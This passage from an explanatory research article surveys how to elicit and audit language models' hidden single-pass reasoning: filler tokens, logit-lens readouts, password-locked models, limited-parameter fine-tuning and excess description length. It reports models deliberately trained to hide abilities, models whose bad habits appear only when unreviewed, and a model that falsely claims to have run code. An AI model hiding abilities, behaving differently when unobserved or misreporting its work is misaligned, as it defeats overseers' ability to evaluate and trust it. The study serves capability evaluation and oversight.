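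Filler helped DeepSeek V3 least on two-fact addition, where the model can look up tungsten and carbon separately, and most on the equations, where each value depends on the one before. If filler helped only with parallel work, one would expect two-fact addition to gain most. Perhaps the chain of equations was already short enough to fit in the network's layers, and the model's difficulty lay in matching values to variable names. Extra positions might help with that much as a second reading of the prompt does.

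Kimi K2.5 could also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues gave it examples in which an answer came straight after filler, and told it not to reason in words. In 1,300 attempts at the equations, 71% of its outputs followed the format. Among these, accuracy rose from 28.7% without filler to 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25. A model can therefore give itself the extra positions, at least when a prompt shows it how. The experiment did not test whether models ever do this without being shown.

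### Which filler, and for which model

Other models and other kinds of filler have given less consistent results. Qwen 3 480B, which has a broadly similar design, improved from 43% to 47% on Brauer and colleagues' letter questions but not on addition. DeepSeek V3 did about equally well on one-fact addition with dots, counting and the alphabet, but about ten points worse with the scrambled sequences. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler's content matters little as long as it isn't disruptive.

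*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found much larger differences. The researchers tested a smaller Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, on four-digit multiplication with 17 kinds of filler. The gain depended on the filler, the task, and whether the prompt contained solved examples. In one multiplication test, ten examples brought accuracy to 90.6%. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised it by about 1.5 points, while adding lists of animals, fruits or colours reduced it to nearly zero. In an arithmetic test, accuracy stayed near zero whatever the filler.

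These failures mean different things. A model that scores 90% without a list of animals and almost nothing with it can still multiply, but the list has presumably pushed it into some other behaviour, such as continuing the list. The researchers say that some filler works by shifting the model's "behavioral mode" rather than through hidden computation alone. The near-zero arithmetic scores, by contrast, may only mean that the problems were too hard for any prompt to help.

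If filler can lower a score by changing the model's behaviour, it might also raise one that way. For example, filler that counts upward might prime the model for arithmetic, even if the model computes nothing at the filler positions. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish this from hidden reasoning, so the evidence from inside the network matters.

### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues first measured where attention goes. In DeepSeek V3 without filler, the share of attention from the answer position to the question peaked at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, that share fell to 3–4% in the same layer, while 13% went to the filler when there were ten filler tokens and 18% when there were 100. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another. Much of the information therefore seems to travel from the question to the answer through the filler, although attention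 patterns don't show what information is carried.

The logit lens gives some idea of what the filler positions contain. On two-fact addition with ten dots, the first number appeared mainly at the first few filler positions and the second number at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both numbers were still present but the sum was usually missing, so the model had mostly remembered the facts and failed to add them. Across the filler positions, the sum was among the ten strongest numbers in 54% of correct cases and 15% of incorrect ones. Some questions about capitals went wrong earlier, since the city's name was also harder to find when the answer was wrong.

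These readings could still be a by-product that has no effect on the answer. To test this, Brauer and colleagues replaced the keys and values at one question's filler positions with those from another question. Keys and values are vectors that attention stores at each position and that later positions read. For example, if one question asked for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128) and another asked for Elizabeth I's age at death plus 93 (162), the researchers would put the Elizabeth question's keys and values into the Mozart question's filler positions and see whether the model's answer moved towards 162.

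The transplant usually moved the other question's answer up the ranking of possible next tokens, but seldom to the top. Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, that answer rose from 96th place to 11th and became the model's output in 13% of cases. On the equations, it rose from 236th place to 15th and became the output in 6.4% of cases. The transplant changed the model's answer in about 35% of the equation pairs, mostly to a number that was right for neither question.

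The contents of the filler therefore shift the answer in a specific direction. Full swaps are rare, which is consistent with the model still being able to read the original question in the prompt. Filler seems to be only one route to the answer.

A further experiment tested whether the location of each number matters. Two-fact questions had 53 filler positions (50 dots and a few formatting tokens), and the logit lens often found the first number at 12 of them. Transplanting only those 12 moved the other question's answer up by 65 places, compared with 70 for all 53. Transplanting the remaining 41 moved it up by only 12 places. The second number gave similar results with 16 positions. This is strong evidence that the logit lens was finding numbers the model used, at least on this task. It would be hard to explain why a few positions produced so much of the effect if filler worked only by changing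 the model's general behaviour.

### Reading the hidden values without knowing them

The researchers knew which numbers to look for in these tests, but someone auditing a model usually would not. For that case, Brauer and colleagues built a procedure that uses only the model's internal states. It applies the logit lens at every filler position in the upper half of the network and subtracts the average over many questions, which removes tokens that appear regardless of the question. It then adds up each token's scores across positions and layers and keeps the 50 tokens with the highest totals. Another language model, without access to the question or answer, guesses from this list what the first model was working on.

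On questions the models answered correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the better of the two judges, included the hidden value in its top two guesses 82–94% of the time, depending on the model and task. When the researchers skipped the judge and took the two strongest tokens of the relevant kind, those tokens included the hidden value 35–85% of the time.

The judge helped most with two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, where it raised recovery from 35% to 82%. Names among the tokens help it pick the right numbers from a noisy list. One list, for example, included the Chinese word for boron and the word "Neptune", along with 5 and 93, the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium. When the researchers removed everything except numbers, the judge's score fell to 36%.

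When Brauer and colleagues instead kept the names and replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, the score fell to 39%. They take this as evidence that the judge selects numbers from the list rather than generating them. That seems slightly too strong, because in the 39% of cases where the judge still succeeded, it must usually have worked out at least one number from the names. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the names also came from the model's internal states, but it means the 82% score doesn't measure how often the numbers themselves were easy to read.

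The equations are a cleaner test because their invented variable names offer no such clues. On them, the procedure recovered the main intermediate value in 82% of cases without a judge, and adding the judge raised that figure very little. To check whether the judge was just guessing, the researchers gave it the list from a different question, and recovery fell to around 1% or less in most of the tests.

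These rates apply to questions that Brauer and colleagues chose because each has a definite intermediate value, such as a number or a city. They say that a goal or an intention to deceive would be harder to find, and that a model might arrange its computation to look harmless. The procedure also requires access to a model's internal states, which outsiders do not have for Claude, Gemini or GPT.

### How long a negative result lasts

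Evidence available in 2023 suggested that filler does not help language models. Three years later, filler can nearly double an open model's score on some problems, probably partly because newer models have gained an ability that older ones lacked. The gain clearly depends on the model, since Qwen 3 480B improved much less than DeepSeek V3 or Kimi K2 under Brauer and colleagues' prompts.

But the methods changed as well, so these two experiments alone can't show how much of the difference is due to the model. The 2023 experiment used multiple-choice questions, and even written reasoning helped little on most of them. The sample prompt in the paper contains no solved examples with filler. Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with clear intermediate steps, told the models to expect filler and showed them five examples of it.

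Results for DeepSeek V3 suggest that the measured effect of filler can depend heavily on how it is tested. The model was one of seven in Leviathan and colleagues' prompt repetition tests of early 2025, where padding with periods brought no improvement. But Brauer and colleagues found that dots and similar filler raised its score by up to 30 points. The two teams used different tasks and may have used slightly different versions of the model. Their prompts also differed in that Leviathan and colleagues told the models that the periods were irrelevant and should be ignored, which could have affected the result.

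A negative elicitation result therefore holds only for the models, tasks and prompts that produced it. A developer who reports that filler does not help a model should say which version of the model and which kinds and lengths of filler were tested, and whether the examples included filler. The tests also need repeating for each new model, since results from one generation may not hold for the next. A positive result is more durable, because a later failure with a different prompt would not undo it. To find out how much of the change since 2023 comes from the models, researchers could run the original prompts and benchmarks on DeepSeek V3, and the newer prompts on whichever older models are still available.

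## How much does fine-tuning add, and does it reveal an ability or create one?

Fine-tuning may succeed where every prompt fails, but because it changes the model's weights, a higher score afterwards doesn't show whether the model already had the ability. If it did, the score from prompting was too low, but if fine-tuning taught it the ability, that score may have been right.

### Hiding an ability on purpose

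A tester who wants to know how well fine-tuning recovers hidden abilities needs a model that certainly has one. Researchers know of few natural examples, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own, which they call password-locked models. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a capable model, such as the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek Coder, to do a task well, and collect its answers.
2. Collect answers to similar problems from a much weaker model, such as Pythia-1B.
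3. Train the capable model to give the strong answers when the prompt contains a password and the weak answers when it doesn't.

The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. In 80% of the training prompts that lacked the password, the researchers inserted a decoy, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that the model would respond only to the right sentence. The model looks weak to anyone without the password, but the researchers can use it to measure the full hidden ability and compare every attempt at recovery with that.

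They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers to other problems, without including the password. When the model had to write a program or a mathematical solution, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, which the model answered with a letter and no chain of thought, recovering most of the hidden accuracy took a few hundred demonstrations.

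Of these tasks, MMLU is the closest to a no-CoT test, so its result is the most relevant to single-pass reasoning. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a whole response gives the model more information than a letter does and is harder to memorise. A choice among four letters conveys at most two bits on average, so 300 answers convey at most 600 bits, and a single program a few hundred tokens long could convey that much. The multiple-choice ability may therefore have been harder to recover only because each example carried less information. A developer who fine-tunes on ten immediate answers and sees no gain has learned very little about the model.

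The researchers also trained the MMLU model to answer badly without the password even though every prompt included one example question with its correct answer. Fine-tuning therefore recovered an ability that a one-example prompt did not. But *The Elicitation Game* (2025), which tested similar models with hidden abilities, found that prompting could recover those abilities on multiple-choice questions. On a coding task, only fine-tuning unlocked the model built to be more resistant. Whether a prompt is enough evidently depends on how the model was locked as well as on the task.

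### When the demonstrations are poor

All of these recoveries relied on good demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama 7B but often did far worse than they could with the password. More demonstrations of the same quality did not close the gap. The researchers say this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

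Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations can also fail to bring out a model's full ability. In one task, the locked model had to explain what was wrong with a faulty program. It stayed well below its ceiling after fine-tuning on reference explanations, but came close after fine-tuning on explanations from the strong model it had learned to imitate. The strong model had reached its level through reinforcement learning, and the reference explanations seem to have been harder for the locked model to reproduce. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* raises the related concern that a model may perform better with inhuman strategies than by imitating people.

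This concern applies less to no-CoT tests, because each demonstration contains only a question and an answer, so it cannot impose a human method on the model or show it a useful one.

Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning for cases where a tester can recognise a correct answer but not supply one. In one, called expert iteration, the locked model attempts 640 problems, the researchers fine-tune it on the 64 best attempts, and the cycle repeats. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code critique when the locked model's weak behaviour was good enough to succeed sometimes. In mathematics, a model that imitated Pythia-1B found too few correct solutions to learn much from. Reinforcement learning on immediate answers would have the same problem with any type of question that a model almost never gets right without written reasoning.

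The prospects are worse if the tester can't recognise correct answers either. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied methods for steering models on tasks beyond human supervision and found none that performed reliably on three realistic challenges. Most no-CoT tests avoid this problem because their questions have known answers.

### Do locked models resemble real ones?

Several results suggest the locks were fairly easy to open. Fine-tuning on problems from one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password. On two of the four tasks, fine-tuning on the weak model's answers slightly improved the locked model, although those answers were exactly what it had been trained to produce when locked.

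One reason could be that the researchers added the lock after the model had learned the task. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small transformers, with 18 million parameters, to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it through later fine-tuning, but the number of demonstrations was still small.

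Naturally hidden abilities may not be as accessible as deliberately hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues had usually trained the model to do the task well before hiding the ability, so one simple condition was enough to bring out the strong behaviour. They acknowledge that good answers may be less "salient" in real models, and they consider their results more informative about deliberate hiding than about ordinary elicitation failures.

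The causes of a no-CoT gap described so far are mostly ordinary. A model that misreads the answer format may need only a few demonstrations, much like a locked model. But if a model identifies the singer of *Imagine* too late in the pass, its training never produced a working route to the answer that a password could switch on. The "few hundred examples" from MMLU could therefore be far too few for some single-pass abilities.

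### Removing the written steps a few at a time

Training on answers alone may also be the wrong approach. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) started with models that wrote out their reasoning and gradually trained them to do without it. Their example is 12 × 34, which long multiplication splits into 48 + 360 = 408. They write every number with the units digit first because this makes the digits easier for the model to predict.

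The model first learns to write the working, 84 + 063, and then the answer, 804. The training text then loses the first token of the working, and the model learns to produce the rest. After that the next token goes, and so on, until the model has to give the answer straight after the question. At each stage, training minimises

loss = −log P(remaining steps, answer | question)

Each removal suddenly changes what the model has to predict, which made training unstable, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, every time they removed a token. They also occasionally removed a few more tokens than the schedule required, so that the model had already trained on examples of the next stage before reaching it.

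They tested the method on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 117 million parameters, using about 808,000 multiplication problems of each size. The columns give the number of digits in the two factors.

| Training | 4×4 | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps removed gradually | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Steps kept and written out | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

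The model learned to do without written working that is typically 246 tokens long for a nine-digit problem. It still generates the 17 or 18 digits of the product one at a time, starting with the units. None of these digits is a partial product, but the model gets a new pass for each one and can read the digits it has already written, so this is not strictly single-pass reasoning.

GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is a cleaner test in this respect because its answers are usually only two tokens long. Deng and colleagues used about 378,000 training examples and obtained these scores:

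| Model | Answers only | Steps removed gradually | Steps written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

Mistral 7B's 51% was higher than the 44% that the much larger GPT-4 scored without written steps when its prompt contained five solved examples. Gradual removal closed 13 points of the 30-point gap between Mistral's answers-only score and its score with written steps. For Phi-3, it closed only three points of a 46-point gap, so the gain measured on one model is a poor guide to the gain on another.

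Fine-tuning can fail because of the training method even when a model has enough layers for the task. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used the internal states of a model that wrote its steps to train one that didn't. This raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on five-digit multiplication from 2% to 96%. GPT-2 Small, with 12 layers, reached 97% on four-digit problems but only 10% on five-digit ones. The researchers reasonably suggested that the method might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations, but gradual removal later brought the same 12-layer model to 95% on five-digit problems.

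On 11-digit multiplication, however, GPT-2 Small still needed some written steps, and its accuracy fell to zero when the last of them was removed. With some steps kept, it scored over 70% and ran four times as fast as with all of them.

### Is gradual removal elicitation?

In the case of multiplication, fine-tuning almost certainly didn't reveal an existing ability. GPT-2 Small was also trained on the same 808,000 problems with answers only, and it learned nothing useful about nine-digit products. If the model had already had the ability and only needed the right format, those answers should have brought it out. The written working seems to have taught the model a procedure it lacked, which it then learned to carry out internally.

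The word problems are harder to classify. Mistral 7B could presumably do much of the arithmetic already, and fine-tuning may have taught it to run several steps in sequence without writing them down. But 378,000 examples are enough to teach a model a lot. The 13-point gain is also not an elicitation gap as defined here, because the 38% baseline comes from a model that had already been fine-tuned, not from a plain prompt.

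These results are better evidence of what networks can be trained to do than of what existing models can already do. They show that a 12-layer transformer can multiply nine-digit numbers without written working if its weights are set correctly, but ordinary training had not produced those weights. Deng and colleagues wanted faster models, and their nine-digit multiplier ran 11 times as fast as the version that wrote its steps. A developer who used the same method for speed could end up with a model whose reasoning nobody can read.

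The multiplication result also means that if fine-tuning a finished model on immediate answers fails, a tester cannot conclude that no fine-tuning would work, because a training set with intermediate steps might succeed.

### How few parameters are enough?

The multiplication result was easy to interpret because answers-only training clearly failed. Fine-tuning on answers usually raises the score, and the tester then has to decide whether it revealed an ability or created one. To help decide, the tester can limit how much the training changes the model. If a tiny change produces most of the gain, the model probably already had most of the ability, because a change that small can add little.

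*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) trained only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters and measured how much of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one this recovered. Training 10–100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered. The pattern appeared across tasks, model sizes and model families, including models trained to reason.

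These numbers are tiny compared with the billions of parameters in some models. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2025) estimates that language models store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that rate, 100 parameters hold about 200 bits, or 25 characters of plain text. The estimate comes from whole models that learned facts during training, so it may not apply to small updates. Even so, 100 parameters stored as 32-bit numbers cannot hold more than 3,200 bits, or 400 bytes.

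A small fine-tuning update can't store thousands of facts about singers and their spouses, but it can easily teach a model to "answer with a name and don't explain". If such an update produces a large gain on two-hop questions, the facts must have been in the model already.

The test gives weaker evidence about whether the model could already combine those facts. A few hundred bits might make an existing mechanism act earlier or more strongly, and the model might then combine two facts that it could not combine before. Because the update is small, this would look like elicitation, even though the model had never used the combined route. The paper describes parameter counts only as "a potential route" for distinguishing elicitation from teaching.

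A small update also works only if the model already has some of the underlying ability. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the model Qwen2.5-Instruct on examples of written reasoning from DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length. Just 29 examples recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter version, but the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters improved little or got worse. The experiment concerned written reasoning, so its numbers don't carry over to no-CoT answers. The comparison between sizes is still useful, because a small intervention that helps a large model but not smaller versions of it cannot alone have supplied the ability.

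### Comparing a suspected behaviour with a control

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used the idea to audit models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They asked whether a model learns a behaviour more readily from a small update if it already has that behaviour in some hidden form.

The study began with five altered versions of Qwen3-8B, each with a bad habit that appeared only when the instructions indicated that nobody would review the replies. One version, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Each had a control model that behaved well in all conditions. Ten prompting attacks brought out the habits at about the same rate in the altered models and the controls, so an auditor who relied on prompts could not have told them apart.

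The researchers then fine-tuned every model on 450 open examples of the relevant habit, updating a random 5% of the trainable parameters. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden habit learned to show it faster. When they updated too few parameters, neither model in a pair learned anything, and when they updated all of them, both learned the habit and the difference disappeared. For most habits, the difference was clearest at 3–10%, but one, leaving tasks unfinished, needed 10–50%.

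To compare behaviours that are not equally easy to learn, Kane and colleagues divide the score from the limited update by the score from the full one:

recovered share = score with a fraction p of parameters ÷ score with all parameters

They applied this method to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sometimes claims to have run code it never ran. A large prompt search by other researchers had uncovered this behaviour but found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. At 5% of parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. These results agree with the prompt search, and it is reassuring that the method worked on a behaviour nobody had planted.

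Kane and colleagues do not establish how often the method gives false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, but they did see something like a miss. When they trained each of the five altered models on all five habits, the model that left tasks unfinished struggled to learn its own habit from a limited update, just as the others did. An auditor without that model's control for comparison would have concluded that the habit was absent.

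The study also measured tendencies rather than abilities. Any of these models could write an angry reply, and the study tested how readily they did so. A model that can't solve two-hop questions in one pass lacks more than readiness. To adapt the method to no-CoT ability, a tester would need a control skill that is about as hard to learn and that the model certainly lacks. Such a skill may be hard to find because training data covers so much.

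### Measuring what the examples taught, in bits

Parameter counts measure how much the model could change, not how much it learned. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes excess description length (EDL) as a measure of learning. Calculating EDL starts with the model's loss on each training example, which is −log₂ of the probability the model gives to the right answer. A probability of 1/4 gives a loss of two bits, and 1/2 gives a loss of one.

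The tester records the loss on each example just before the model trains on it for the first time, so that the model has never seen the answer. After training, the tester measures the average loss on new questions. Then

EDL = sum of the losses before training on each example − number of examples × final test loss

Suppose that a model trains on four examples and ends with a test loss of 0.4 bits:

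| Example | Loss before training on it | Final test loss | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Total | 4.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

The model absorbed 2.5 bits, most of them from the first example. If it had needed 1,000 examples with an average excess of 0.8 bits each, the total would have been 800 bits.

Donoway and colleagues explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code based on the model's current predictions, and both train their copies on each answer before she sends the next. The less the model expects an answer, the more bits it takes to send. The final test loss is the number of bits each answer would still take after training, and EDL is the total number of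 bits Alice sent beyond that. Those extra bits went into improving the model's predictions of new answers.

If the training answers are random, the model can memorise them but cannot improve on new questions. Each new answer takes as many bits to encode at the end of training as at the beginning, so EDL is zero on average, no matter how long training lasts. Testers can check this by shuffling the answers in the training set and confirming that the measured EDL disappears.

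A single example can make a large difference if the model only needs to find out which task the tester means. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", which could be answered with "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". One example is enough to show a model that can already add which kind of reply the tester wants. The sharp drop after the first example in the table would fit this explanation.

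Teaching should look different. If a skill has many separate parts, the model cannot generalise well until it has seen most of them. Donoway and colleagues compare this to collecting a full set of coupons, when each draw gives a random one. For n coupons, the expected number of draws is

n × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

A model that had to learn 100 single-digit products from random examples would need about 519 examples on average to see every product. As it nears full coverage, each further example makes the others more useful, so EDL per example can rise before it falls. For an ability the model already has, Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the training set grows. If the model in the table trained on 1,000 examples and only the first four contributed to its EDL, its EDL per example would be 0.0025 bits instead of 0.8.

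### Does the measure work?

Donoway and colleagues use simplified models for their own examples, but they also summarise experiments with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. In the most informative experiment, the researchers first taught the model a skill such as multiplication. This made later training look like elicitation and reduced the information it required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The experiment is better evidence than a comparison between naturally easy and hard tasks, because the researchers knew the model already had the ability.

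*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to more tasks, including reading comprehension and science questions, and also finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it, for comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from one example were enough to elicit a large part of what a model could do.

When a model already has an ability, Donoway and colleagues find that training a small set of parameters begins to perform worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01–0.1 bits of EDL per trained parameter. When training has to create the ability, this happens at about one bit or more. They have no theory that explains these values, so testers should hesitate to use them as fixed boundaries for new tasks.

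There is also no total in bits that separates revealing an ability from creating one. An EDL of 800 bits might be small for a new language and large for a change of format. The total can also be low when the model learns a substantial new skill that applies to few questions. A rule that saves one bit on 5% of test questions contributes only 0.05 bits per question on average, even if the model had no trace of the rule before. EDL also depends on the training method, so comparisons between tasks or models are fair only if the method stays the same.

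EDL tracks probabilities rather than correct answers, and probabilities can improve when accuracy doesn't. The smaller Qwen models that gained little or no accuracy from the 29 reasoning examples still improved their loss on held-out data, so EDL might have correctly registered some learning.

When training gradually removes the written steps, the model learns from those steps as well as from the answers, so a tester who counted only the answer tokens would miss much of what it learned. The total could then be small enough to suggest that fine-tuning had only elicited an existing ability, even if the model had learned a whole procedure from the steps.

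### When the model is only learning the format

Fine-tuning usually teaches a model the format of the answers before their content. If the training answers all begin "The answer is", the model quickly learns those words, and its loss falls. Donoway and colleagues show that this produces an early burst of EDL, after which EDL per example drops. The drop resembles the pattern expected of elicitation, even if the model lacks the ability and learns it slowly afterwards. They therefore recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer, or converting outputs to a standard form before scoring.

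Scoring only the answer does not fully solve the problem for no-CoT answers. Suppose a model that normally explains first has a 90% chance of starting an explanation after the *Imagine* question and a 10% chance of answering at once. When it answers at once, it gives "Yoko Ono" 40% of the time. The name then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, a loss of 4.6 bits. About 3.3 of those bits come from the tendency to explain first, and only 1.3 from uncertainty about the answer. Fine-tuning that removed only this tendency would cut the loss by more than two thirds.

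A model either starts explaining or answers directly with its first token, so the probability of a short answer's first token depends on both format and content. A tester can separate the two by supplying the format in advance, for example with an empty reasoning block, or by comparing only the probabilities of possible answers. In the example, the second method would give "Yoko Ono" a probability of 0.4 both before and after the habit disappears, and the 3.3 bits would drop out of the calculation.

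The same confound affects parameter counts. If training 50 parameters recovers half the gap between a plain model and a fine-tuned one, it may have done so by teaching the model to answer immediately. This hardly matters to a tester who wants the best no-CoT score, because a model that answers correctly once it stops explaining already had the ability. It matters if the tester wants to know whether the rest of the gain, which needs thousands of parameters, has the same cause.

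### Interpreting a gain on two-hop questions

Suppose a model answers 42% of two-hop questions correctly when its prompt includes five solved examples, and 60% after fine-tuning on immediate answers to 500 other questions. The tester wants to know whether the original model already had the ability behind the 18-point gain or whether fine-tuning created it.

Training a few hundred random parameters would be an easy first experiment. If it produced most of the gain from fine-tuning, the model could not have learned many new facts from the training questions. To check whether the update only changed the format of the answers, the tester could try the updated model on one-hop questions, whose answers it already knows. A similar gain there would suggest that the model had mainly learned to answer immediately.

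EDL would help most if the tester measured it for training sets of several sizes, say 10, 50 and 500 questions, and compared only the probabilities of possible answers. A steady fall in EDL per example would favour elicitation, and an initial rise would suggest that the model was learning a new ability. Neither the bits nor the parameter count shows whether the model combines two facts. EDL measures any improvement in prediction, so learning to guess plausible spouses would count too. Training on invented facts can prevent such guessing, though it introduces artefacts of its own.

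If fine-tuning produced no gain, the tester could run the same test on a password-locked model. This would be a version of the model that answers two-hop questions well but has been trained to do so only when given a password. If fine-tuning on the same 500 examples recovered the ability without the password, the original model's failure to improve would be some evidence that it lacked the ability. It would not be proof, since a natural ability might be harder to bring out than a locked one. The failure would be little evidence if the locked ability didn't return either. Training the model while gradually removing the written steps could then show whether the network has the capacity for the two-hop computation, but success would not show that the original model could already perform it.

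When a model retrieves the first fact too late in the forward pass, there may be no clear answer to whether fine-tuning elicited the ability or taught it. If an update of a few hundred bits fixed the timing, it would be odd to say either that the model could already answer or that fine-tuning had taught it the answer. The amount of training required is then more informative than the label. A model that needs only a few hundred bits to answer in a single pass could gain that ability through minor further training, perhaps without anyone intending it, while one that needs 800,000 worked examples probably could not. Anyone forecasting opaque reasoning has to treat these two models differently, even if both score 42% today.

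## When is success or failure on two-hop questions an artefact of the test?

A two-hop score can overstate or understate a model's ability. A model may answer the *Imagine* question correctly by association, without working out who sang it. It may also fail because the tester chose facts that it cannot combine, although it can combine others. Testers can prevent the model from answering by association if they invent the facts, but the model may then fail because it cannot combine invented facts.

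### Combining two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues generated 693 triplets, each containing a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. No existing text connects Russ with Showing, so a model cannot have memorised the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written reasoning and once without. These demonstrations gave the models a chance to learn how to combine facts. For the other 243, the researchers trained the models on only the single facts and saved the two-hop questions for the test. They phrased every item in 30 ways, producing 68,580 question-answer pairs, which they used to fine-tune Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The test prompts also contained 20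 solved examples.

All four models recalled the single facts well and could generally combine them in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also measure the probability of the correct city. It was about as low as when the cities were shuffled among the questions, so exact-match marking was not hiding partial progress.

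The models may have identified Hay too late in the pass to look up her birthplace. But Balesni and colleagues point out that if training scattered facts evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs of facts would be in the right order by luck, so accuracy would be around 50% rather than at chance. They tested the idea by training the facts about marriages into roughly the first dozen of Llama's 32 layers and the facts about birthplaces into the next dozen, then training all the layers on two-hop questions. The model's loss on the correct answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also damaged its recall of single facts, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of layer order.

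They also tried to teach the first hop directly. During fine-tuning, they rewarded the model for representing the spouse in layer 10, at the last word of the phrase that describes the spouse. The model learned to do this for the triplets in its training data but not for new ones. Because it still did not identify the spouse on the test questions, we can learn little from the experiment about whether identifying the spouse correctly would have helped. The researchers acknowledge that the reward also gave the model no reason to use the spouse for a second lookup.

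### Changing where the facts come from

When Balesni and colleagues presented the facts differently, Llama 3 8B did answer some two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning. In one experiment, they put both facts about a triplet into the same training document. In another, they did no fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, mixed with those of ten other triplets.

Neither success proves that the model can combine two facts from memory. If "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" always occur in the same document, the model can learn to associate Russ with Showing directly, as the researchers suggest. Placing facts about other people between the two facts weakened the effect, and with ten other triplets in between, accuracy fell to chance. When the facts are in the prompt, the model only has to find and connect them, without recalling them.

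Newer models also do much better when the prompt supplies the facts. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained the facts under invented names, the models correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops. When they had to rely on memory, they correctly answered only 37–64% of two-hop questions, although they could recall every fact involved. But the same models could name a node two steps away in a synthetic graph only 9–40% of the time, so how well they combine information depends on the task.

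A model may also need a lot of training before it can connect facts in a prompt. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) tested models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, on a puzzle of seven short sentences: three birth years, three statements each linking two people born in the same year, and a question. The transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, but they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

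The most informative experiment by Balesni and colleagues combined an invented fact with a real one. For example, they trained Llama 3 8B on the statement that Scala is the favourite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, a fictional person. They then asked who created her favourite language or when it was released. The model could have learned those facts about Scala only from its original training. Across 17 sets of such facts, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. It therefore combined the facts in roughly three out of ten cases where it could recall both. Nadia's name never appeared near that of Scala's creator in the training data, so a learned association between the two names can't explain the correct answers.

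### How the first experiment suggested a false limit

The first experiment alone gave good reason to conclude that these models cannot combine facts without writing out their reasoning. It used solved examples and fine-tuning, checked that the models knew the facts, and measured probabilities as well as accuracy. GPT-4o failed along with the smaller models. Balesni and colleagues called an earlier version of their paper "The Two-Hop Curse".

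But Llama 3 8B, one of the models that failed, succeeded when one of the two facts was real rather than invented. The experiment therefore showed a much narrower limit: the models could not combine two facts learned separately through fine-tuning. That limit matters little for oversight, because a model planning something harmful would mostly use facts from its original training or its prompt. A developer who took the failure as general would be too confident that a model must write out its complex reasoning.

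The error is easy to make because the usual remedies for an elicitation gap, better prompts and further training on two-hop questions, leave the facts unchanged and so do not correct it. A tester can guard against it with a positive control, a version of the task on which the same model and prompt should succeed if the model can combine facts at all. The Scala experiment was such a control for Llama.

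### Right answers without two-hop reasoning

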